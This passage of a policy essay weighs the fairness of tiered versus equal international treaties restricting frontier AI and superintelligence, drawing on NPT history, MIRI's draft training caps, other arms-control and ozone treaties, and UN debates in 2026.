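If all three are true, the treaty wrongs the states it restricts, even if nobody ever attacks them.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India made this case while the NPT was still a draft. On 28 September 1967 its delegate, V. C. Trivedi, told the Geneva committee negotiating the treaty that the American and Soviet text gave a small group of states a "tacit licence" to enlarge their arsenals and banned nuclear weapons only for states that had none. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967), he saw no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". Other delegates had urged realism about what the nuclear powers would accept, and Trivedi answered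 that expecting enthusiasm from states the treaty would make less secure was just as unrealistic.

The best-known version of the argument appeared after India's nuclear tests of May 1998, in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), written by an adviser to India's prime minister. Singh asked why nuclear weapons should make the five recognised powers more secure but be dangerous in India's hands, and why deterrence should work in the West but not in India. He argued that any reason the five gave for keeping the bomb was also a reason for India to have it. He added that many other states were under an ally's nuclear protection, while southern Asia and Africa had none, and called these different standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

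Singh would have accepted either universal disarmament or equal security for the entire world. The argument from discrimination therefore does not necessarily support a ban, because a world in which every state had the bomb would also end the discrimination.

*NPT@50*, a study of government archives by the Indian research institute IDSA, traces "atomic apartheid" back to earlier speeches by another Indian delegate, M. A. Husain, in 1967 and 1968. He was attacking the treaty's rule on peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for large excavations. The United States had offered to carry out such explosions for other countries commercially, without giving them the devices. Tiered treaties on AI could contain a very similar offer, since non-frontier states would use frontier models through an API and never hold the weights.

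India's motives were mixed. IDSA concludes that the government had decided to reject the treaty before the final joint draft reached the committee in March 1968, partly to keep open the option of building a bomb. In a private note that April, Husain admitted that it would be hard to justify disarmament measures in a treaty about the spread of weapons, but he recommended repeating the argument to justify India's refusal to sign. An article in the South Asian magazine Himal also dismissed talk of nuclear apartheid as an excuse for the 1998 tests. The argument can still be sound despite these motives, but India's refusal is weak evidence that a fairer treaty would have won its signature.

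### Article VI and the extension of 1995

States that did join the NPT also complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. Bukhari (2025), in *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*, points out that the disarmament duty in Article VI has no deadline and no means of verification. Malaysia told the parties in 1995 that the two largest arsenals had grown from 38,700 warheads in 1970 to 40,000, and those of the other nuclear-weapon states from 400 to almost 1,200. Judging by these figures, the world's stock has since fallen by about 70 per cent. But the five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons and are modernising them.

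The 1995 conference removed the other parties' main form of pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. Article X allowed the parties to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that 111 states sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension. Indonesia, Malaysia and a dozen others wanted rolling 25-year periods, which would have given the parties regular occasions to judge whether the nuclear-weapon states had kept their promises. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, noted that a majority supported indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote.

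Malaysia's delegate immediately denied there was a consensus. He believed a secret ballot would have gone differently and said that indefinite extension gave the nuclear-weapon states "carte blanche". Onderco (2021), in *Networked Nonproliferation*, writes that most parties had opposed extension when the question came up. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of American policy at the time, argues that the United States' dominance after the Cold War allowed it to entrench a regime widely considered unjust.

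In return for the reluctant states' agreement, the conference also adopted a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, estimates that without these decisions perhaps a third of the parties would have refused to agree. But the parties permanently gave up their leverage in exchange for political commitments they had no good way to enforce.

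Even China, one of the five nuclear-weapon states, said in 1995 that the extension did not entitle them to keep their weapons forever. An early draft at the 2026 review conference repeated this principle, but negotiators had removed or weakened it by the last draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The dispute over Iran was the immediate reason the conference failed, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five powers' resistance to serious discussion of disarmament.

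### The reply from consent

A state that freely accepts a disadvantage has less reason to complain about it. The NPT's parties chose to join, and any of them can leave. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN relies on the same principle when it denies that the TPNW affects India, which it says is "bound solely by the treaties to which it has given its sovereign consent". On that view the NPT never bound India either, so Singh was objecting to terms that his country had been free to refuse.

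Consent shows at most that a state has waived its complaint. It doesn't make any of the three premises false, and whether the waiver holds depends on what the state received for it. If Brazil gave up the bomb partly because the nuclear powers promised to disarm, their failure to disarm weakens the case that Brazil accepted the present arrangement. The 1995 decision is harder to fault on these grounds than Malaysia suggested, because every party had accepted Article X, which allowed a majority to extend the treaty over the objections of the rest.

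Consent would do less to justify an AI treaty than it does to justify the NPT. India refused to sign the NPT and still built a bomb, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied before the treaty existed. A state that refused an AI treaty might still be unable to buy advanced chips, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply. It would lose little more by signing, so its signature would not show that it thought the terms were fair. Governments in 1968 also knew what a nuclear weapon could do, but a state that gave up frontier AI indefinitely could not know how much it was giving up, because nobody knows what the technology will be worth in twenty years.

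### Fewer holders, more security

Supporters of the NPT also argue that the restricted states are safer because of it. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, but only nine have the bomb today. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that most states weighed the advantages and drawbacks of building one and decided against it. Security guarantees, export controls, sanctions and a growing norm against acquiring nuclear weapons made that choice easier. Brazil and Argentina once had weapons programmes, and each is safer because the other stopped, whether or not the five powers deserve their arsenals.

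Trivedi argued that proliferation would continue unless the existing powers also stopped making weapons. He was mostly wrong. Since India's first test in 1974, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired the bomb, and South Africa gave it up. He had a better case that the threat to non-nuclear states came from the nuclear powers' arsenals. According to Asterisk, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Bukhari reports that supporters of the TPNW doubt that the effects of a nuclear war would stop at the borders of the states that fought it.

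A related reply challenges the third premise. If every additional holder makes the world more dangerous, whoever it is, a treaty has good reason to stop at the number that already exists. Having been first then matters because it is easier to stop a state from acquiring a weapon than to take one away, and the argument does not require France to be wiser than India.

But this reasoning favours having as few holders as possible, ideally none. The NPT permitted five because those states would not disarm. Other governments could reasonably take that refusal as given and accept the treaty as the best available, but the five can hardly use their own refusal to justify their privilege.

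No state has superintelligence, so a treaty that froze the current number of holders would ban it for every state. A treaty that allowed only the United States and China to try to build it would create a privileged class, whereas the NPT recognised one that already existed. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case because American and Chinese companies already have it, and it would be hard to take it away from them.

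The security reply also works differently if the main danger is that an AI system escapes human control. Suppose that each project to build superintelligence has a probability p of ending in such a disaster in a given year, and that the risks are independent. With n projects, the probability of at least one disaster is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each project's yearly risk, p, is 1 per cent, the total yearly risk is about 9.6 per cent with ten projects and 2 per cent with two. Every state would be safer with two, including those that had to give up their own projects. But if the two were rivals who hurried, and p rose to 5 per cent for each, the total would be about 9.8 per cent, slightly worse than with ten careful projects. Under a ban that everyone obeyed, the total would be zero.

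In the nuclear case, much of a restricted state's benefit came from its neighbours' restraint. Few non-frontier states could build superintelligence soon, so Brazil would gain little from Argentina's promise not to. The danger to both would come almost entirely from the projects the treaty allowed. Brazil would face the same risk of disaster as the United States, but the United States would get most of the profits and influence if its project succeeded.

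Brazil could object that other governments were exposing its people to a possible catastrophe without giving them a say. This complaint goes beyond discrimination, because a treaty that let every state build superintelligence would treat them all alike but endanger them even more.

The security reply is much stronger where the danger is misuse. If a frontier model could help terrorists design a pathogen, Kenya would be safer if only two well-guarded copies of the weights existed than if there were twenty. A treaty that banned superintelligence for everyone but had tiers for frontier AI would keep this benefit without letting any state build the most dangerous systems, as long as the ban held.

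A tiered treaty could also avoid the second premise by choosing its privileged states for a better reason. It might give privileged status to any state that showed it could secure model weights and test systems properly. The NPT has no such test, and its cut-off date would make one pointless. But no state could pass the test for superintelligence at present, since nobody has shown how to keep such a system under control.

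### A temporary privilege, paid for

Defenders of the NPT describe it as a bargain in which the nuclear powers keep their privilege only until they disarm, and meanwhile help the other states benefit from nuclear energy.

Trivedi rejected this description before the treaty was finished. "Nobody wants any compensation," he told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in June 1967 (*Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting*, 1967). India and the other non-aligned states wanted every country to stop producing nuclear weapons. He did not even count this as disarmament, because no country would have had to destroy a weapon. If the complaint is about unequal duties, compensation can make the treaty worth signing, but it does not make the duties more equal.

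Compensation might achieve more in an AI treaty. A state that gives up frontier AI loses income, medical discoveries and public services as well as military power, and other states can share or replace much of this. Control is harder to replace, because the US government could still cut off access to an American model, as it did with Fable.

The history of Article VI also gives non-frontier states good reason to distrust a supposedly temporary privilege with no end date. They could insist that the privilege lapse on a fixed date unless a majority of them voted to renew it. Malaysia's 25-year periods would be far too long for AI, because a privileged state might build superintelligence before the first vote.

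### Consent, procedure and results

Whether a treaty is legitimate depends partly on the standard for judging it. Under a consent standard, a treaty is legitimate if every state it binds has freely agreed to it. Under a procedural standard, it is legitimate if the parties made it and run it under fair rules that give each of them a proper say. Under a results standard, it is legitimate if it protects the people it affects better than the available alternatives would.

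The 1995 extension fares best when judged by its results, because the treaty survived and few states have acquired the bomb since. The procedure met Article X's requirement for a majority, but reluctant states did not get the secret ballot that might have shielded them from pressure. Malaysia and Syria did not consent to the extension, though they and the other parties had agreed to the method of deciding it.

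Some lawyers deny that consent is essential. *The Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Light of the Prohibition of Genocide* (Swazo and Islam, 2024) argues that the non-nuclear majority could bind the nuclear powers to a ban. It draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who challenged the idea that international law rests on consent alone, and on the UN's International Law Commission, which holds that certain fundamental norms bind every state once a very large and representative majority accepts them. India's position on the TPNW is incompatible with this argument.

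Restricted states should be careful with this reasoning, because majorities can also favour tiers. The 111 sponsors of indefinite extension in 1995 were a clear majority of the parties. If the United States and China persuaded most governments to accept a tiered AI treaty, the same reasoning might be used against the few that refused.

Export controls on AI chips fail the tests of consent and procedure, since the excluded states neither agreed to them nor voted on them. They could still pass on results if they kept dangerous models away from terrorists. If a treaty reserved superintelligence for two states, every government might sign it willingly and have an equal vote on its council. The treaty would still fail on results if one of the two permitted projects lost control of its system.

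## Whether an equal ban is fair to states without frontier AI

An equal ban would not give India the grievance it had against the NPT, because no state would keep a right that the others gave up. But it could still be unfair. If a city bans new buildings over ten storeys but lets existing ones stand, every landowner is under the same rule, yet the owner of a fifty-storey tower now has a view that nobody can block. States without frontier AI could make a similar complaint about a cap on training.

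The complaint that an equal ban is unfair concerns frontier AI more than superintelligence, which no state has. An enforceable ban would also cap frontier AI, and American and Chinese companies have already passed the limits that MIRI proposes.

### A frozen lead

MIRI's draft caps training at 10²⁴ operations for every party. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ to train Grok-3, released in February 2025. That is about 460 times the cap, and developers have probably trained larger models since. If the agreement took effect tomorrow, a new company in Kenya could not use as much computation to train a model as xAI already has.

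The draft would let people keep using Grok-3. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained above the cap by mid-2025. They would leave these models in use because many have published weights, and nobody can recall the copies. That reason does not apply to models that exist only on a company's own servers, because a government could order the company to switch them off. But the draft would let companies keep selling access to those models too.

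Owners could do little to improve these older models, because further training would be limited to 10²³ operations, about 0.02 per cent of the number already used to train Grok-3. The lead would therefore neither grow nor shrink.

Normally a latecomer could catch up by using better methods. If the number of operations needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, the time until a run at the cap could match Grok-3 would be

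t = ln 460 / ln 3 ≈ 5.6 years

But the draft forbids the research that would make this possible. It also bars parties from teaching or publishing prohibited methods, while engineers who learned similar methods before the agreement would still know them.

In practice the gap would be narrower than a factor of 460, because a model's ability does not rise in proportion to the operations used to train it, and because a Kenyan company could download an open-weight model trained above the cap and adapt it. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10²³ operations would be enough for further training on about 170 billion tokens. That is far more text than exists online in Hausa or Amharic, so the limit would hardly hinder a developer who wanted a model to work well in those languages. Latecomers would lack only the models that companies had never published, though these may include the best ones.

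The rules on hardware could make the lead last longer. Parties could normally buy chips from one another, but they could transfer chipmaking machines only if the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, agreed by consensus. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. The Council could also limit the world's yearly chip production to what was needed to replace old chips and expand modestly. If every owner only replaced its old chips, the United States would keep most of the world's AI computing power.

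Smaller projects would also need permission from the United States and China. Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could start, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve it in writing. This would apply to American companies too, so neither country could approve a run alone. Kenya, however, would have no inspector with a say over a run in California.

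### Lost growth and shared danger

The economic case against the ban is that poorer states need growth more than rich ones do. An extra $1,000 a year can transform the life of a family that lives on $2,000, but a family with $80,000 might hardly notice it. The amount of growth at stake is very uncertain. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) cites a World Bank report that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade. It also cites a much lower International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 per cent over ten years.

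Poorer states would not lose all of this under a ban. The World Bank's estimate depends on countries quickly improving their electricity supply, internet connections and skills, none of which requires training a larger model. MIRI's draft would also permit and encourage specialised AI, such as for diagnosing disease and discovering drugs. Poorer states would lose only the growth that depends on general models better than today's, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much that is.

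On the other side, these states share the danger of superintelligence without having a say in whether anyone builds it. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe that a ban would prevent, L a state's loss if it happened, and b the state's gain from unrestricted AI if it did not. Compared with having no treaty, the ban benefits the state if pL is greater than (1 − p)b, or

p > b / (b + L)

If the gain is a tenth as large as the loss, the ban is worthwhile when p is above about 9 per cent. If they are equally large, p must be above 50 per cent. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. At that level, a ban that removed the whole risk would be barely worthwhile in the first case and not worthwhile in the second. However, it is hard to see how any economic gain could be as large as the loss of a country's entire population.

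In an extinction, L would be much the same per person in every country, so the dispute about fairness is mostly about b. Critics of the ban think b is high for Kenya because growth would relieve poverty. Supporters think it is low because Kenya would not control superintelligence. The company or government that did would decide which countries benefited, and it might use its power against them.

Supporters also argue that non-frontier states lose less because they were not about to build superintelligence anyway. This is true of most of them. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, training a model on Grok-3's scale would cost about $775 million, more than almost any company in Belize or Zambia could afford. The argument is weaker for India, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which have the money or the engineers to approach the frontier within a few years but lack a stock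 of frontier models to rely on. These countries might therefore lose more from the ban than either the poorest states or the United States.

This argument is uncomfortable even where its facts are right, because it makes a country's poverty a reason why taking away its opportunities does little harm. Scher and colleagues expect the halt may have to last decades, and a country that could not build frontier AI in 2026 might well have been able to by 2046 without it. Few people in 1980 would have expected South Korea to become a leading maker of advanced chips.

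The two sides also compare the ban with different alternatives. Supporters compare it with an unrestricted race, which may well be worse for Kenya. Critics can accept that and still compare the proposed ban with one that has the same limits but shares existing models, computing power and decision-making more widely. This alternative could prevent superintelligence about as well. The fairness objection therefore strongly supports adding to the terms of an equal ban, but gives little reason to reject it.

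### What non-frontier states have asked for

Governments without frontier AI have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in its rules. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who presided over the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, said that 128 delegations had spoken about AI, up from five in 2022 (The Straits Times). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects eleven governments' positions from that week. None of the eleven governments calls for a ban on superintelligence, and several take positions that would make one harder to negotiate.

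| Country | Position in September 2026 | Bearing on an equal ban |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but slowing must not let a few countries or companies control access | Acceptable only if others share the decisions and the existing models |
| India | Every nation has the right to develop its own models | Hard to reconcile with a low cap |
| Nigeria | Fear should not decide its technological future | Likely to object to lost growth |
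| Argentina | Governments should not regulate AI in advance | Opposed in principle |
| Barbados | Every state should have the chance to shape the rules | Incompatible with a council of two |
| Turkey | A UN convention on AI | A convention could contain a ban or tiers |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Supports a fund for building AI capacity and links AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt | Likely to want money and investment in return |

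Pakistan's foreign minister said he feared "gatekeeping." The word fairly describes a rule under which an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve a medium-sized training run in Karachi. His objection would apply even though the cap itself would be the same for everyone.

The Congolese position also shows that some of these states have something to bargain with. South Africa likewise tied AI to its mineral resources and wanted to process more of them at home. Both countries might ask for part of the chip supply chain in exchange for joining a ban, but the United States or China could refuse under MIRI's rule on chip-making machines.

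The Group of 77 (G77), the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, now has 134 members. At the group's ministerial meeting in September 2026, India urged members to move "from being rule-takers to rule-shapers", according to The Tribune's *India calls for greater Global South voice, UNSC reform* (2026). In its *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), the group reaffirms the equality of states and complains of unfair structures and outcomes in the world's technological systems. An equal ban without remedies would respect the equality of states but would not address the complaint about unfairness.

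The G77 has also backed new UN bodies on AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every country. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Civil-society groups used the first session to demand an approach to AI led by the Global South, according to the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). Kenya and the United States have the same right to speak in the Dialogue, but the Dialogue cannot impose limits on either country.

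UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries (*Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). He later told the G77's foreign ministers that their support for setting up the fund was important (reported in WAM's *UN Secretary-General urges G77, China to advance financial, climate, technological justice*, 2026). Zambia and China co-chair a group of UN members that promotes AI capacity-building. At an event they organised with a Chinese science association, Zambia's ambassador called for investment in local engineers and institutions so that developing countries could shape how they use AI (reported in iAfrica's *Zambia and China Push for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Forum*).

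These requests are only indirect evidence about an equal ban, because the governments were mostly talking about existing AI and had no draft treaty to respond to. A state that wants affordable computing might still support a ban on superintelligence if the treaty supplied that computing.

### The declaration led by Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched the declaration on frontier AI that Canada also signed. Its full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Accounts of that week sometimes use this title and sometimes refer to a declaration by 22 countries that AI must stay under human control, but both are the same text. The background to Aguirre's statement on the UN meetings omits the title but gives the same date, two leading countries and number of countries, and the Call also contains the demand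 for human control.

The 22 signatures at the launch covered only 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Other leaders can still add their names.

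The Call is not binding and does not ask for a ban. Its organisers deliberately left out any demand to slow or pause development, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). They want mandatory tests before companies deploy their models, independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want every region to have scientific capacity and evaluators it can trust, and stronger oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

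Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed international institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA is an awkward model for an equal ban because the NPT requires its safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. A close copy might inspect data centres in Kenya but not in America. The OPCW would be a better model because its inspectors visit every party on the same terms.

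The Call is fairly weak evidence of what poorer countries want. Eleven of its 20 countries are in Europe, only Kenya and South Africa are in sub-Saharan Africa, and none is in Latin America. India, Brazil and Nigeria did not sign at the launch.

In November, France published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which begins with a shared interest in advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power. The call promises wide access but doesn't include a ban, and a treaty that was fair to non-frontier states would need both.

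### The same goal with different burdens

Earlier treaties have softened a common prohibition for poorer states. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and knowledge for permitted purposes. The article provides no budget and specifies no quantities, and the parties have long disagreed about what it requires. Some exporting countries coordinate export controls on chemicals through an informal group called the Australia Group, and Iran and others argue that these controls violate Article XI. An AI treaty that merely promised access to the benefits of AI would probably lead to the same dispute over chips.

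The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let developing countries delay their obligations by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled chemicals. Developed countries had to stop using the best-known group of these chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons, by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from a few exempted uses. In 1990 the parties also agreed that developed countries would pay into a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries runs the fund. China and India joined the Protocol only after the parties had agreed on the fund, which suggests that money can win over states that think a ban is unfair.

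The ozone treaty's ten-year grace period would be hard to copy in a ban on superintelligence. Damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually, so a country that used few ozone-depleting chemicals could continue for ten years without doing much harm. But a single training run could be enough to produce superintelligence, and any exempt country might succeed during those ten years. Companies from the frontier states could also move their projects to exempt countries.

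Extra time would be safer for the administrative duties than for the ban itself. MIRI's draft gives each party 120 days to find all its groups of chips above the limit, move them into declared facilities and submit a register, which it must then update at least every 90 days. Each party also needs an agency to police research. A state with few chips and a small civil service could get more time and help from foreign experts to set up its agency, while the ban on large training runs would still apply from the first day. The draft already makes one financial concession, because only members of the Executive Council pay for the coalition's regular budget.

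The most direct remedy for the frozen lead would be to share the models behind it. A treaty could require owners to sell access to every party on equal terms. It could also place copies of the weights in a few inspected data centres run jointly by non-frontier states, so that neither the United States nor China could cut off the service alone. Copying a model costs almost nothing compared with training it, and wouldn't require anyone to break the cap. But the owners would want compensation, and each additional copy would give thieves another target. Miotti's draft treaty would instead remove the lead by banning the possession and use of any model above its cap. That would be more equal but leave Kenyan users worse off too.

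Shared models are of little use without chips to run them. If all of Guterres' $3 billion went to renting chips at $3 per chip-hour, it would cover about 114,000 H100s for a year, just over 0.5% of the world's AI computing power in May 2026. That would be enough for about 1,800 training runs at MIRI's cap, or for a great deal of everyday use by hospitals and schools. But the fund is also meant to pay for skills and data, so it would buy much less computing than that, and the money would run out unless donors renewed it.

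Non-frontier states would also need a say in how the treaty worked. Under MIRI's draft, each party has a representative in the division that defines restricted research, and the Executive Council can invite other parties to join its debates. But the Council chooses whom to invite, and each of its members can veto the technical body's decisions. A committee like the one that runs the Montreal fund, with equal numbers from frontier and non-frontier states, could oversee access to models and computing without slowing urgent safety decisions.

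Regular reviews could correct terms that turned out to be unfair, but relaxing the cap would let the frontier states' lead grow again almost immediately. If the parties raised it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, for example, an American company with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could finish a run at the new limit in about 23 days, while a company with 1,000 would need more than six years. To limit this, the parties could announce an increase several years ahead and use the time to build shared data centres, or reserve the first larger runs for projects that included non-frontier states.

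## Why leading AI states would prefer tiers

Most ways of making an equal ban fairer to Kenya or India would require the United States and China to share their models, pay for other countries' computing or let other countries vote on the cap. A tiered treaty would require less of them. They could keep training larger models while everyone else promised not to, so the treaty would protect their lead.

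Both governments value that lead. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Even some Americans who want slower development want to stay ahead. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace but also urged democracies to maintain a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

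A tiered treaty would also place most inspections in other countries. If it followed the NPT, inspectors would visit data centres in São Paulo but not in Texas. Under MIRI's ban, foreign inspectors would work inside the largest American and Chinese data centres, and Scher and colleagues admit that this might leak sensitive information.

They also expect their agreement to impose costs on industry and financial markets. Tiers would instead benefit the leading companies, because a Brazilian firm that could not legally train a frontier model might have to pay an American company for access to one. This matters to a government whose economy depends on the industry. Trump vowed in September not to allow the "destruction" of American AI companies over what he considers unjustified fears, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*.

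Finally, each leading state can believe it is the safer developer. Trump told CBS in early November that "China has no guardrails," according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and endangering global security, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. A government that thinks this way can regard its own exemption from a ban as a safety measure, but it would have no such reason to exempt its rival. Each leading state would therefore prefer to be the only one in the upper tier.

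### A model of the choice

An invented example can show when these advantages outweigh the danger. Suppose a leading state must choose between a tiered treaty, under which it continues to develop AI, and a ban that works perfectly. Let V be its gain from continuing if nothing goes wrong, B its gain under the ban, L its loss in a catastrophe, and p the probability of a catastrophe if development continues. The expected gain from continuing is (1 − p)V − pL. The leader prefers tiers when this is greater than B, which is true when

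p < (V − B) / (V + L)

With V = 100, B = 40 and L = 1,000, the leader prefers tiers below a threshold of 60/1,100, or about 5.5 per cent, and the ban above it.

A non-frontier state may value the same treaties differently. Suppose it gains only 20 under tiers, because it has to buy access to frontier AI from the leaders, and 35 under a ban, because it keeps today's models and no foreign power pulls further ahead. It then prefers the ban at every value of p, even zero.

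| Probability of catastrophe | Leader under tiers | Leader under a ban | Non-frontier state under tiers | Non-frontier state under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| 1% | 89 | 40 | 9.8 | 35 |
| 5% | 45 | 40 | −31 | 35 |
| 10% | −10 | 40 | −82 | 35 |

The results depend heavily on the values assumed. If the leader thinks that winning the race would let it dominate the world, it may put V at 1,000, and the risk below which it prefers tiers rises to 48 per cent. If it puts L at 10,000 and leaves V at 100, that threshold falls to about 0.6 per cent. Not every non-frontier state would prefer the ban. A government that expected cheap access to American models and rapid growth might value tiers at 50, and would then prefer them as long as the risk was below about 1.4 per cent.

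The model also leaves out the risk from the rival's project in the upper tier. Suppose the American and Chinese projects each have an independent 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 5.9 per cent. A leading state that would choose tiers when counting only its own 3 per cent would choose the ban once it counted both projects.

Nor does a fixed V allow for the possibility of losing the race. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI compares AI to a footrace with a large prize for the winner and a punishment for the loser. A runner who is nearly at the finish line should keep running. But if both runners are still at the start and can agree to cancel the race, cancelling seems the obvious choice. To put this in the model, let w be the leader's chance of winning, and suppose that the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 50. Then

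V = 100w − 50(1 − w)

A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning has a V of 85 and prefers tiers if the risk is below about 4.1 per cent. At 50 per cent, V is 25, less than the 40 it would gain under a ban, so it would want a ban even if AI were perfectly safe. The same is true at any chance of winning below 60 per cent. A government's view of a ban may therefore depend as much on how far ahead it thinks it is as on how dangerous it thinks AI is.

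People within a state also have different interests. A president may get credit for economic growth within one term, while a catastrophe might come under a successor. Shareholders in an AI company gain far more from continuing AI development than most citizens do, but they all share the danger.

### Nuclear bombs and germ weapons

The nuclear powers' response to the TPNW fits the model fairly well. *The Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Perkovich, 2017) reports that in December 2016, 113 countries in the UN General Assembly voted to negotiate a ban, while 48 voted against or abstained. Most of those 48 relied to some degree on an ally's nuclear weapons. North Korea was the only nuclear-armed state to support the negotiations, but has never joined the treaty.

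The United States, Britain and France boycotted the talks, saying the proposed ban "fails to take into account the requisite security considerations" and would not eliminate nuclear weapons. In the model's terms, V was high for them because they relied on the bomb to deter attack, and B was low because they did not expect their rivals to disarm. Japan, which relies on American protection, worried that a treaty made without the nuclear powers would deepen the division between states with and without the bomb.

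Perkovich thinks the critics had a point. The draft had no rigorous means of verification or enforcement, and he expected a ban to put more pressure on democracies than on governments that could ignore public opinion. But better verification might not have won over the nuclear powers. Russia would have had reason to refuse even a ban that everyone obeyed. When President Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons in 2009, Russian leaders suspected a plot, because the United States would have had a greater military advantage in such a world.

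The great powers have accepted equal bans on weapons that mattered less to them. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences." His government had also concluded that they added little to its nuclear deterrent and that a poorer country could make them much more cheaply than an atomic bomb.

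V was therefore small for the United States, which also benefited from a ban because it would discourage other states from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and imposed the same prohibition on every party. The Soviet Union broke it, but the United States had been willing to give up its weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. A leading AI state that gave up frontier AI would depend much more on its rival's honesty.

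Chemical weapons were a closer decision. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed that the United States destroy 98 per cent of its stockpile within eight years of a treaty's entry into force and keep the rest until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. This would have created a small tier within the ban. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991, soon after the Gulf War, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets no party keep such a reserve. The United States still had nuclear weapons and the world's strongest conventional forces, so the last 2 per cent of its chemical arsenal was worth less to it than a treaty that other states would sign.

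Nixon's description of germ weapons closely resembles what supporters of a ban fear from superintelligence. If American and Chinese leaders came to share that fear, they might accept an equal ban as he did, though they would have no equivalent of the hydrogen bomb to fall back on.

### The American position

The US government has so far rejected global rules on AI altogether, and it has not asked for a tiered treaty. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the US delegation to the February summit presented "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty".

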